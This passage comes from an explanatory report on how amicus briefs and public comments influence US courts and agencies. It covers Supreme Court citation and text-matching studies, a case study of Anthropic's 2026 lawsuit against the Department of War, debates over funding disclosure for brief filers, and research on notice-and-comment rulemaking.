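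The figures also imply, though Kearney and Merrill don't remark on it, that in more than two out of five of these cases the only amicus brief cited in the Court's main opinion had supported the losing side. The Court may have cited some of these briefs for a fact or for background. It probably cited others to set out an argument and reject it, much as agencies cite comments they don't accept. A citation in a majority opinion therefore doesn't prove that the filer's side won.

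Kearney and Merrill raise a further doubt about citations of winning briefs. The justices or their clerks may go through the briefs for material only when writing the opinion, after the case has been decided. A citation would then be evidence that the brief was useful in writing the opinion, but not that it influenced the decision.

### Borrowed words

A justice can use a brief without naming it, so Collins, Corley and Hamner compared the texts directly. They used the plagiarism checker WCopyfind to compare 229 majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms with the 2,016 amicus briefs filed in those cases. The program searched for shared strings of at least six words, allowing for light editing and skipping case citations. The researchers then calculated how much of each opinion matched each brief.

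On average, 2.7% of an opinion's text matched a given amicus brief. Earlier research using similar software found 9.8% for the parties' briefs and 4.3% for lower federal court opinions. About 21% of the amicus briefs had no match. The highest figure was 35%, for a federal government brief in a 2003 case.

Next they estimated how the amount of matching text varied with each feature of a brief, holding the others constant. A typical brief matched 1.8% of the opinion, or about 200 words. In the table, "more" means an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much briefs differ. The word counts are approximate conversions of the percentages.

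| Feature of the brief | Change in matching text | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The Solicitor General filed it | +135% | +270 |
| It repeats more of the brief of the party it supports | +30% | +60 |
| One of nine respected private groups filed it | +24% | +50 |
| Its wording is clearer | +13% | +25 |
| A state filed it | +13% | +25 |
| It repeats more of the lower courts' opinions | +9% | +20 |
| Its sentences are shorter | +6% | +10 |
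| It repeats more of the other briefs on its side | +5% | +10 |
| Its position is closer to the opinion writer's ideology | +4% | +10 |

The nine private groups, which include the ACLU and the US Chamber of Commerce, are the ones that former clerks in Lynch's survey said get a more careful reading. The result for ideology was not significant at the usual 5% level, even on a lenient test. There was also more matching text when the brief was longer, and less when the case had more briefs.

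The two measures of writing quality are crude. A program measured clarity by counting words in categories such as causation, certainty and hedging, along with the share of long words. It measured plain language by average sentence length. Neither measure captures the quality of the legal argument, so the table doesn't show how much a better argument helps. The analysis also doesn't account for whether a brief supported the winning side, which would be an obvious reason for it to resemble the majority opinion.

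When justices repeat an amicus's words, they are rarely rejecting its argument. The researchers picked 60 briefs at random from those with some matching text and read the paragraphs around all 1,032 matched phrases. Opinions used only 7 of the phrases (0.7%) to reject the amicus's argument. The researchers explain that justices are expected to answer the parties and the lower courts but can ignore an amicus they disagree with.

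This largely settles whether the shared wording is hostile. It doesn't show that the justices agreed with the other 99.3%, because many of those phrases could be neutral descriptions of a statute or a dispute. The result is also hard to reconcile with Kearney and Merrill's data, in which majority opinions cited many losing briefs, but the two studies probably measured different habits. The Court quotes only a few per cent of briefs, while 79% of the briefs in the later study shared some wording with the opinion, so most of the shared wording must appear without credit. Justices may tend to name an amicus when they want to respond to it, but borrow convenient phrasing without naming the source.

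Some of the overlap may not be borrowing, because lawyers who write about the same statute often use the same six words in a row. Collins, Corley and Hamner reply that if this were common, far fewer than 21% of briefs would have no match, and the overlap wouldn't vary so regularly with who filed. Their reply is reasonable for the Solicitor General, whose lead over other filers is too large to be explained by common legal phrasing, but it is less convincing for their findings about repetition.

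### The puzzle of repetition

Courts tell amici not to repeat what the parties have said. Under the Supreme Court's Rule 37, a brief is welcome if it raises relevant matter that the parties have not, while one that doesn't "burdens the Court, and its filing is not favored". Richard Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote in 1997 that most of the amicus briefs he had read in 16 years merely lengthened a party's brief, and that judges should not allow such filings. Fifty years earlier, Justice Robert Jackson had complained that the only new fact in a brief from a newspaper publishers' association was the number of member newspapers.

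The Court's opinions seem to favor briefs that repeat a party's arguments over briefs that add new ones. In *Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court*, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (1997) compared the arguments in all the party and amicus briefs on the merits from the 1992 term with those in the Court's majority opinions. Briefs that offered new information were no more likely to have their arguments adopted. The Court was much less likely to adopt arguments from briefs that only added points missing from the party's brief, and this held after controlling for several other explanations. Spriggs and Wahlbeck concluded that an amicus's influence doesn't depend on the independent information it supplies. The results from the plagiarism software, which cover terms ten years later, are consistent with this. Of all the features a filer could choose except length, repeating the party's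 brief had the largest effect.

Part of the puzzle comes from the method. Suppose a party's brief and an amicus brief share a 20-word sentence, and a justice copies it from the party's brief without opening the amicus brief. The software still credits the amicus brief with 20 words. A second amicus brief that says only new things gets no credit, even if a clerk read it closely. Repeating a party's words would then appear to give an amicus brief more influence, although neither amicus brief had any effect.

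Collins, Corley and Hamner say they measured repetition partly to allow for language that was already circulating in the case. But they also treat the same measure as evidence that justices find repeated arguments more believable, and it can't serve both purposes. They also admit that the software can't identify text that came only from an amicus.

The sizes of the effects also suggest copying from a common source. Opinions share the most text with the parties' briefs, less with lower court opinions and the least with amicus briefs. Repeating the parties' briefs increased an amicus brief's match with the opinion by 30%, compared with 9% for repeating lower court opinions and 5% for repeating other amicus briefs. We would expect this order if justices mostly copied from the parties and the lower courts, and amici got credit for saying the same things.

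Spriggs and Wahlbeck compared arguments instead of strings of words, so shared phrasing is less of a problem for them. Repeated arguments still are, because when the Court accepts a party's argument, it also accepts the argument of every amicus that repeated it. The Court is also reluctant to decide issues that only an amicus has raised, which puts briefs made up entirely of new points at a disadvantage. Spriggs and Wahlbeck's finding is good evidence that such briefs seldom get their arguments into an opinion, but much weaker evidence that a filer gains by repeating what the party has said.

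If repetition does have some real effect, one possible reason is familiarity. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, whether or not it is true. Another possible reason is corroboration. A clerk may sensibly trust a claim about how hospitals keep records if both a party and a hospital association make it, provided the association reached its view independently. But corroboration should also make it useful to repeat what other amici say, and doing so increased the match by only 5%.

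Convenience fits the data better. Opinions that contained more wording from the parties and lower courts also contained more from amici, as one would expect if some opinions are written with less effort. Clearer briefs, which are easier to copy from, had more matches too. The match with a given brief fell by 31% in cases where the justices spoke more at oral argument, a sign that they thought the case important. Those cases were also usually more complicated, so importance may not be the whole reason. But if justices mostly borrow to save time, the wording they take will often be in the parts of the opinion that matter least to them.

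Finally, justices may use briefs to support conclusions they have already reached. In that case, a brief that repeats the winning argument is useful as an extra authority. The small effect of ideology is slight evidence against this, since a justice looking for support should prefer briefs from her own side. But the researchers measured the opinion writer's general leanings, not her view of the case, and a conservative justice who has decided to rule for a criminal defendant will want liberal briefs. None of these studies can show when a justice made up her mind, so none can show whether a brief persuaded her or supported a decision she had already made.

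### Scholars' briefs

People most often suspect justices of looking for support when they cite briefs by academics. In *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions* (2026), Feldman examined 103 such briefs, signed by more than 2,300 scholars, that the justices cited between the 2015–16 and 2024–25 terms. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, had the most, with six cited briefs and 838 signatories. Three other cases had four cited briefs each.

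About ten cited briefs a year is few for a Court that receives hundreds. Feldman collected only briefs that the justices cited, so his data can't show whether a scholar's brief is more likely to be cited than anyone else's. A few law schools, including Harvard and Stanford, appear repeatedly in the data, but they may also file more briefs.

Historians or people in related fields wrote seven of the cited briefs, and economists wrote another seven. Recent rulings have made some constitutional rights depend on historical practice, so a justice who applies those rulings needs historical evidence, and the parties' lawyers are rarely historians. Scholars can therefore tell the Court something new, but a justice who has already decided also has a reason to look for a historian who agrees with her. Feldman acknowledges that a citation may reflect either new information or a search for support, and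 thinks which one it reflects varies with the case, the justice and the type of expertise.

### An AI case: *Anthropic v. Department of War*

No large dataset can show what a particular citation did, so this section follows the briefs through one ruling. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, and soon afterwards designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in a federal court in California on 9 March.

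Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, asked to file an amicus brief the same day. Judge Rita Lin accepted the first five briefs in her *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) and let anyone else file without asking permission. She gave supporters of Anthropic's request until 13 March and opponents until 17 March. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that at least twelve individuals or groups had filed by the first deadline:

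- employees of OpenAI and Google
- five free-speech, libertarian and technology groups, filing together
- Microsoft
- former service secretaries and retired senior military officers
- the law professor Alan Rozenshtein
- former senior national security officials
- Catholic moral theologians and ethicists
- industry trade associations
- ACT, which represents app developers
- the Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of investors
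- a union of government employees
- human rights organisations

Nearly all of them supported Anthropic, but the human rights organisations supported neither side. The *Statement* (2026) from Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, quoted a co-signer who said that neither the company nor the department could define for itself what counts as lawful use of AI in choosing targets.

The brief from the investors and the Freedom Economy Business Association called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin mentioned the phrase at the hearing on 24 March, saying she didn't know whether it was murder, but that it looked like an attempt to cripple Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Two days later she temporarily blocked the measures. In the introduction to her opinion, she used the phrase again, writing that the measures "might not be murder" but that the evidence showed they would cripple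 the company.

Lin clearly took the phrase from the brief, but it is much less clear that the brief led her to her conclusion. When she explained how the measures would harm the company, she relied mainly on statements from Anthropic's executives, which she would have had without any amicus brief. The executives described cancelled contracts, more than $180 million in failed deals, and a possible loss of billions of dollars in revenue.

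The same is true of most of the opinion. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. The claim required protected speech, a government response that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and evidence that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. On protected speech and motive, Lin relied on the company's public statements, social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, and an internal memo that complained of the company's "hostile manner through the press". She cited amici only on deterrence, which the government had not disputed. Those amici, the technology employees and investors, said that the measures were discouraging debate.

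She cited no amicus brief for her other main legal findings. She held that the government had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, that the designation probably exceeded the statute, and that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. She based these findings on earlier cases, the text and history of the statute, and the government's documents.

Amici contributed most on the public interest, which a judge must weigh before issuing this kind of order. Lin cited the military leaders' warnings of harm to readiness and safety, the technology employees' fears for open discussion of AI risks, and the app developers' statement that sudden changes would be costly for small firms. These harms fell on people other than Anthropic, and those people could describe them better than the company could. Even on this question, the briefs were probably not decisive,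 because Lin had already written that likely constitutional violations weigh heavily in favour of an order, and the order didn't require the government to keep using Claude.

Altogether, she cited five of the twelve or more briefs, a far higher share than the Supreme Court quotes. But judging by her stated reasoning, she would very likely have reached the same result without them. The briefs she didn't cite may still have influenced her. She didn't cite the joint brief by the free-speech groups, for example, although her main finding concerned free speech. That brief may have repeated what Anthropic's lawyers said, or it may have helped her think through the issue.

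The same court received another round of briefs before its final ruling. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in June with the same four allies as before, again supported Anthropic, as did the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) and a group of 149 former judges. The human rights organisations again supported neither side. According to Parloff's live account (2026) of the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin said that the record was largely the same as in March and that the government's evidence had, if anything, got worse. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment, due process and administrative law claims, and set the designation aside.

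Anthropic had to challenge a second designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the department had acted reasonably and had violated neither the First Amendment nor due process. Two courts reached opposite constitutional conclusions about largely the same events, which makes it harder still to credit the California result to the amici there. In October 2026, the government's appeal against Lin's March order was still pending in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

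## Who files amicus briefs, who pays for them, and can their facts be trusted?

Anthropic's lawsuit drew at least twelve amicus briefs in its first week. Between 1946 and 1955, the Supreme Court received 531 amicus briefs, an average of fewer than one per case. Franze and Anderson (2020), in *Amicus Curiae at the Supreme Court*, counted 8,041 in the ten terms to 2020, about 15 times as many. Within those ten terms, the average rose from nine briefs per argued case to 16, and only 4% of argued cases had none.

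Prominent cases attract far more. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, had six amicus briefs, and *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, had 23. *Grants Pass* had 110 in 2024, according to McKee (2025), in *Which Supreme Court cases are actually important?*

The Court has made filing easier. Kearney and Merrill date its open-door policy to the late 1950s. Since January 2023, filers have needed neither the parties' consent nor the Court's permission, according to the DRI Center for Law and Public Policy, which speaks for defence lawyers and has asked the appeals courts to make the same change. Writing and printing a brief still takes money and time. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court gave amici 12 days instead of the usual six weeks or more, and McKee suggests that this helps explain why such an important case drew only 28 briefs.

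### Who files

Supreme Court Report, a website that analyses the Court's docket, counted 15,481 briefs in cases that reached the Court from its 2017 term through its 2025 term, excluding the federal government's. Of these, 47% came at the petition stage. Three-quarters of the 6,700 filers filed only once.

The 25 busiest private filers and associations led 2,395 of the briefs, or about 15%. The table sorts them by type.

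| Type of filer | Number in the top 25 | Briefs led | Share filed at the petition stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative and libertarian groups | 17 | 1,590 | 63% |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 1 | 263 | 54% |
| Liberal and progressive groups | 3 | 244 | 20% |
| Lawyers' associations | 2 | 199 | 44% |
| Law professors | 1 | 52 | 42% |
| Local governments' lawyers | 1 | 47 | 85% |

Conservative and libertarian groups led two-thirds of these briefs and used most of them to urge the Court to take cases. Liberal groups mostly filed after the Court had agreed to hear a case. The Court had a conservative majority throughout these years, so conservative groups had more to gain from getting cases heard.

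The mix may be quite different among the other 85% of briefs. Supreme Court Report credits each brief only to the first organisation named on it, and it counts the states separately. Trade associations that file once or twice a decade don't appear in the table, though together they could easily file more briefs than the Chamber of Commerce. Scholars also file under many names besides "law professors".

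The federal government files few amicus briefs, but the justices cite them at a much higher rate than other filers' briefs. In cases with signed opinions from the 2019–20 term, Franze and Anderson counted 24 briefs from the Solicitor General and 768 from nongovernmental filers. The justices cited 15 of the Solicitor General's briefs (63%) and 76 of the nongovernmental ones (10%).

### How lawyers recruit amici

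Allison Orr Larsen and Neal Devins argue in *The Amicus Machine* (2016) that many Supreme Court amicus briefs now start with lawyers who specialise in the Court, rather than with groups that notice they have a stake in a case and decide to file. These lawyers choose which outsiders the justices should hear from and recruit them, which Larsen and Devins call "wrangling". They then coordinate what the different briefs will say, which the two call "whispering".

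Suppose a hospital challenges a federal rule on patient records. Its lawyers might ask a medical association to describe how the rule affects treatment and a group of economists to estimate its cost. If former officials think the rule is unnecessary, the lawyers might help them find a law firm willing to write a brief for free. The hospital's lawyers would also try to keep the briefs from repeating one another or contradicting the hospital's own.

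Nobody knows what share of briefs begin this way, because no rule requires a party to reveal that it recruited an amicus. In Feldman's data, the same groups and lawyers repeatedly appear together, which is consistent with recruitment. Franze and Anderson also found that firms with specialised Supreme Court practices wrote around 40% of the nongovernmental briefs that the justices cited in 2019–20.

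Larsen and Devins mostly defend the practice. It does address the old complaint that amicus briefs repeat the parties' arguments, because a lawyer who assigns each ally a different subject removes much of the repetition. Judge Posner made a version of this complaint when he refused to accept a brief in *Ryan v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*. He blamed the litigants' allies for most of the repetition, and said he would now examine requests to file in a "fish-eyed fashion".

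But coordination also makes agreement among amici less informative. In *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue* (2020), Justice Samuel Alito cited almost twenty amicus briefs on a single point, the anti-Catholic origins of a ban on state aid to religious schools, according to the ABA Journal's *When the Supreme Court cites your amicus brief*. Their agreement would be good evidence if each group had done its own research. But a judge usually can't tell whether the groups did that or relied on the same few historians or one legal team's reading list, which would make their agreement worth little more than a single brief.

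Groups also have reasons of their own to file. Lisa Soronen, who ran a centre that files briefs for state and local governments, told the ABA Journal that a citation "makes it so much easier to say that we made a difference". The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, was the third-busiest filer in Supreme Court Report's count. In *WLF Tops Supreme Court Petition-Stage Amicus Filers in Legalytics Report* (2025), it advertised that the Court had taken six of the 13 cases in which it had filed at the petition stage that term, or 46%, compared with a general rate of 4%. The foundation chose those 13 petitions, so the comparison overstates its influence, but donors may find it persuasive. A group that needs such results has reason to back likely winners, and to file in the most famous cases even if it has nothing to add.

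### The worry about capture

*Jaffee v. Redmond*, the case in which Justice Scalia complained about self-interested organisations, shows how amicus briefs could give judges a distorted view even if every brief is honest. A police officer had shot a man dead, and the man's family wanted the notes from her counselling sessions as evidence. Psychiatrists, psychoanalysts, counsellors and social workers had associations that could explain the value of keeping such notes confidential, and the Court sided with them. Nobody filed a brief for the people this ruling harms, who will one day need a therapist's notes to prove a case. They have no association because they don't yet know who they are.

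Scalia thought the Court should have made up for this imbalance by caring more about the truth than the filers did, and wrote that it had "failed that expectation". His argument didn't depend on anyone having lied or hidden anything, because judges will hear far more about some consequences of a ruling than others if only organised groups file.

Undisclosed money could make the imbalance worse. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, has campaigned for years against what he sees as a small set of donors financing many groups with different names, which makes support look broad to the justices when the money comes from one source. In 2020 he called the Supreme Court's disclosure rule "plainly inadequate". He and Representative Henry Johnson then asked the federal judiciary to require more disclosure. U.S. Courts' *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)* records the request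 and its outcome.

Defenders of open filing answer that filing more briefs doesn't seem to win cases, as Kearney and Merrill's data suggest. If one donor pays for ten briefs that make the same argument, the last nine are probably a waste of money.

Open filing also helps weak parties. McKee notes that litigants with few resources or inexperienced lawyers tend to attract more amici. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers led 155 briefs in Supreme Court Report's data, more than all but three other filers. A defendant whose lawyer has never argued in the Supreme Court can get free help from lawyers who have argued there many times. A rule that made filing harder would probably hurt that defendant more than a company with a large legal budget.

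These answers deal well with the fear that judges count briefs, but less well with hidden funding. Lynch's survey and Mann and Fronk's results on business filers suggest that judges and their clerks care who files a brief. If judges discount arguments from interested companies, a company has a good reason to pay a group that looks independent to make the argument instead, and one such brief might be enough.

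### What filers must disclose

The Supreme Court's Rule 37.6 requires an amicus to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it. The amicus must also name anyone else who helped pay, except its members and lawyers. Governments are exempt. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29 requires almost the same disclosures in the federal appeals courts.

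The request from Whitehouse and Johnson concerned Rule 29. A committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the appeals courts' rules worked on changes to the rule for years and published a draft for comment in 2024. Besides addressing funding, the draft would have ended the right of private amici to file whenever all the parties consented, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Opposes Proposed Amendments To Federal Rule Of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024). The foundation called the proposal "constitutionally suspect".

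*Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025) reports that the committee received more than 400 letters and that lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants opposed the proposal. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) gives a milder account, in which opposition to the disclosure rules was considerable but the public "did not speak with one voice". The committee retreated anyway and kept the right to file by consent. In April 2025 it also voted down a plan to require disclosure when a party supplied at least 25% of an amicus's annual revenue, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*.

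One contested provision that survived the comments would have required an organisation to name any member who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 for the brief. The aim was to stop donors from avoiding disclosure by joining a group just before paying for its brief. NTUF, which opposed the change, reports in *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026) that the judiciary sent the package to the Supreme Court in September 2025 and that it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

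The judges in charge of the rules withdrew the provision in March 2026, before it took effect, because the leadership of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, feared for the privacy of new members. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) says the committee voted 5–1 in April, with one abstention, to delete the provision. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reports that the committee above it unanimously approved the revised rule on 3 June. The rule still needs the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. A Reuters report reposted by the blog Abusive Discretion gives 1 December 2027 as the starting date for another disclosure amendment at the same stage, so Rule 29 is unlikely to change before then.

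This history is also evidence on whether outside comments change decisions. The letters appear to have helped defeat the 25% plan and save filing by consent. Commenters also objected at length to the new-member provision on privacy grounds, but the committee dropped it only when senior judges objected too. According to the minutes of the April meeting, a staff member remarked that the leadership's views were the new element. The letters may still have had some influence, since one judge on the committee cited the "very negative reaction" to the proposal, along with doubts about how large the problem was.

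The table compares the appeals courts' current rule with the revised proposal.

| Situation | Current Rule 29 | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A party or its lawyer wrote or paid for the brief | The amicus must say so | The amicus must say so and name them, and the party must do it if the amicus doesn't |
| A party owns or controls most of the amicus | No specific duty | The amicus must disclose it and name the party |
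| A non-member gave money for the brief | The amicus must name the donor, whatever the amount | The amicus must name the donor if the gift or pledge was over $100 |
| A member gave money for the brief | No duty | No duty |
| A donor supports the amicus in general | No duty | No duty |
| The amicus is less than a year old | No duty | The amicus must state when it was created |

The proposal would also require an amicus to describe its history and experience and explain how its brief will help the court. These additions would expose a party that speaks through a group it controls, or a group set up for a single lawsuit. The rule on outside donors, the target of Whitehouse's campaign, would barely change. It would newly cover pledges but stop requiring disclosure of gifts of $100 or less.

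The largest gap is general funding. A foundation that pays half of a group's yearly budget doesn't have to appear in any brief, provided it doesn't earmark the money. NCRP, which campaigns for more progressive philanthropy, looked at eight groups opposed to immigration that filed or organised briefs in *Trump v. Barbara*, the 2026 case on birthright citizenship. On average, 66% of their funding was for general operations. NCRP opposes these groups, and its figure doesn't show that any donor had the case in mind. But if a donor of general funds did, neither version of Rule 29 would require the brief to name that donor.

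The committee knew about these gaps. Eid's report says that exempting members "allows for easy evasion", since a donor only has to join the group. The committee kept the exemption because a group normally speaks for its members, and because removing it would have favoured large organisations. A small group that has to "pass the hat" for each brief would have had to name its donors, while a large one could have paid from its general budget and named nobody. The committee left out general donations because most have nothing to do with any brief.

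Privacy is a serious objection too. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a hostile state could not force a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. Members of an unpopular group today might also stop contributing if a court filing would identify them. Among Whitehouse's opponents, Smith and Lucas (2025) go further in *It's a Trap! A (Likely Unconstitutional) Solution in Search of a Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. They argue that judges should decide cases on the merits, regardless of who is involved. Perhaps judges should do that, but the committee concluded that courts do sometimes consider who an amicus is.

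Knowing who paid for a brief helps most when a judge has to take its claims on trust, such as a description of how an industry works. It helps much less with a legal argument, which a judge can check against the statute and earlier cases. Knowing the funder also can't establish whether a statistic is right.

### Facts that nobody has tested

In *The Trouble With Amicus Facts* (2014), Allison Orr Larsen studied what lawyers call legislative facts. These are general claims about the world, such as how common a practice is, as opposed to the facts of a case, such as who fired a gun. She went through the justices' citations of amicus briefs from 2008 to 2013, picked out those that supported a claim of this kind, and looked at what evidence the briefs had offered for it. About one in five citations, 124 in all, supported such a claim. In a later review, reported by the ABA Journal, she put the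 share at about half.

The Supreme Court has relied on some briefs that gave little or no evidence for their factual claims. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Court allowed background checks on contract workers at a government laboratory. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that more than 88% of US companies carry out such checks, citing a brief led by the Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members include firms that sell them. The brief gave no source for the figure. In *Florence v. Board of Chosen Freeholders* (2012), the Court let jails strip-search people arrested for minor offences. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited a brief from a law-enforcement union and others for the claim that more gang members were entering jails, but the brief gave little evidence for it.

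At a trial, the other side could have challenged both claims. A witness testifies under oath, and the opposing lawyer can ask where a number came from, how the researchers chose their sample and who paid them. The judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Appeals courts normally work from the trial record, but an amicus brief is filed after that record has closed, and its author never has to answer questions about it. The opposing party can respond in its own brief, but it has limited space and may face a dozen or more amicus briefs without knowing which sentence a justice will use. It may find out only when the Court publishes its opinion, which is too late to object.

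Larsen told the ABA Journal that she doesn't want justices to ignore outside information, but she worries that they will keep returning to the same sources without testing them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who sat on the Court until 2022, defended technical briefs in 1998, saying they make judges "educated lay persons". He had a point, because the Court often has to predict how a ruling will affect people who aren't in the case, and the trial record may contain nothing about them.

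The only people who have the relevant information often have a stake in the outcome. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court ruled that juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Oregon, the only state besides Louisiana that still allowed split verdicts, filed a brief on how many pending appeals the ruling could affect. Oregon was as well placed as anyone to count those appeals, but it also had a strong motive to make the number look large. The majority and the dissent both discussed the brief, so the figure received at least some scrutiny within the Court.

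Larsen's examples show that a claim can get into a Supreme Court opinion without anyone checking it. They don't show how often such claims are false or that the claims decided the cases, and the 88% figure may well be correct. The increase from a fifth to a half is also somewhat uncertain, because the two reviews may have counted differently. But Franze and Anderson independently noticed that the justices almost never cite briefs that just repeat the parties' arguments, and seem to prefer those with facts about the world. In 2019–20 those facts included the reasons drivers lose their licences and the health benefits of contraception.

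Courts are therefore worst equipped to check the information that Posner wanted from amici. Larsen has called for more transparency and stronger disclosure rules in testimony to Congress and to President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court. Disclosure would not have exposed the problem in *Nelson*, where the filer's commercial interest was plain from its name and anyone who checked could see that the source was missing. Requiring amici to supply the data behind each factual claim, and giving the other side time to answer, would address the problem more directly. Anderson told the ABA Journal that any reform would probably have to come from Congress, because the Court doesn't appear to see a problem.

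## Do public comments change the rules that agencies write?

A court can strike down a US agency's rule if the agency ignored a significant public comment, whereas a court may ignore an amicus brief without explanation. Comments therefore ought to have more effect than briefs, and researchers have spent almost thirty years studying whether they do.

### From draft to final rule

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which usually fills them in through notice and comment:

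1. The agency's staff draft a proposal. They may consult anyone they like at this stage, and have no general duty to consult the public.
2. The agency publishes the proposed rule with a preamble, which explains the reasons and evidence behind it.
3. Anyone may send comments until a deadline, usually through the website regulations.gov.
4. Staff sort the comments by issue and decide what to change.
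5. The agency publishes the final rule. Its preamble summarises the objections and answers them, but only the regulatory text is binding.
6. People or firms that the rule harms may ask a court to strike it down.

Agencies can skip the comment period in some cases, such as rules on military affairs or where they show "good cause".

An agency's explanation of a rule is often far longer than the rule itself. Phillips and Moffa (2026) describe a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The proposal was 102 pages long, and 21 of those pages contained changes to the regulations. The SEC evaluated 183 separate comments and held 20 meetings with members of the public. Its final rule had 30 pages of binding changes and 179 pages of justification and replies. A federal appeals court still found the SEC's analysis insufficient.

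### How judges created the duty to respond

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies only to consider comments and to give a concise statement of a rule's basis. Levin traces how judges expanded that requirement until agencies were writing 179-page replies to comments.

In 1968 a federal appeals court reasoned that judges couldn't properly review a rule unless the agency's accompanying statement showed which major policy issues had come up and why the agency had responded as it did. In 1977 another appeals court held that an agency was not acting rationally if it left vital questions from commenters completely unanswered. The duty to respond to comments began as a way to test whether the agency had thought the matter through, and an unanswered objection was evidence that it hadn't. During the same period, courts also began requiring agencies to disclose the scientific data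 behind a proposal so that people could comment on it usefully.

The Supreme Court could have stopped this development by applying its 1978 ruling that courts may not invent procedures that no statute or regulation requires. In 2015 it called the duty to respond a procedural requirement without explaining how the duty fitted that ruling, even though it relied on the same ruling to reject a different procedure. Levin still regards the duty as settled, because administrative lawyers broadly accept it and several conservative justices have since relied on it. Kovacs (2018) is much more critical, arguing that the requirements judges have added to rulemaking contradict the statute's text and history and have made it harder for agencies to issue rules at all.

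The duty is powerful because an agency that neglects it can lose months or years of work. The EPA's lawyers look for comments whose language suggests a coming lawsuit, according to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental policy.

A response to a request for information has no such force. The agency hasn't proposed a rule, so a court has nothing to strike down if the agency ignores what people send. Many of the federal AI consultations that Tran and colleagues collected have not led to any regulation. Governments can require agencies to respond to comments outside rulemaking. A 2007 federal bulletin, for example, told agencies to invite comments on guidance documents with large economic effects and to post their responses.

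### Does business do better than everyone else?

The duty requires agencies to reply to comments, but not to change their rules. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of 11 rules from three agencies, summarised in *When Will They Listen?*, was one of the first systematic attempts to see whether comments led to changes. They seldom led to significant ones, and businesses had no more success than other commenters. Agencies did sometimes make a change when commenters agreed that it was needed. Similarly, William West found in 2004 that only 16 of 42 rules had changed significantly between draft and final version, and he couldn't tell whether comments were the reason.

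Two years later, Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 low-profile rules from four agencies and concluded that interest group comments often affected the final text. She and Jason Webb Yackee then used the same rules to study which groups benefited. According to Fan and Yao's summary, only business commenters influenced the content of final rules.

A bias toward businesses has at least three possible explanations. Officials may be captured by the businesses they regulate. Businesses may send better information, because they know what a rule would cost them and can pay people to write it up. Or agencies may expect businesses to object, and so propose stricter rules than they want so that they have something to concede. Businesses would then look influential even if they got only what the agency had planned to give them.

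Who comments also matters. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that changes after the comment period favoured industry over the public interest by about four to one. Industry had sent about 20 times as many comments as public interest groups (81% of the total against 4%, according to Jotwell), so the EPA may have given each industry comment no more weight than anyone else's. The comparison is rough, since one comment may ask for a dozen changes, but it suggests that some of industry's advantage comes from being able to comment on technical rules at all.

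### What kind of request succeeds?

Golden and the Yackees studied mostly obscure rules. Stuart Shapiro wrote *When Will They Listen?* for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, to see whether agencies behave differently when a lot of money is at stake. He took 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million in a year, and the rules drew an average of 1,126 comments. From the preambles, his assistants recorded 708 issues that commenters had raised, along with what the commenters wanted and how the agency replied.

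| What commenters asked for or argued | Issues | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 149 | 54% |
| Less stringent regulation | 202 | 41% |
| More stringent regulation | 268 | 35% |
| An economic argument | 341 | 29% |
| An argument that the agency lacked legal authority | 42 | 14% |

The last two rows overlap with the first three because they describe the argument, not the request. The gap between requests for less and more regulation was small enough to be due to chance. It also did not matter whether one commenter or several raised an issue.

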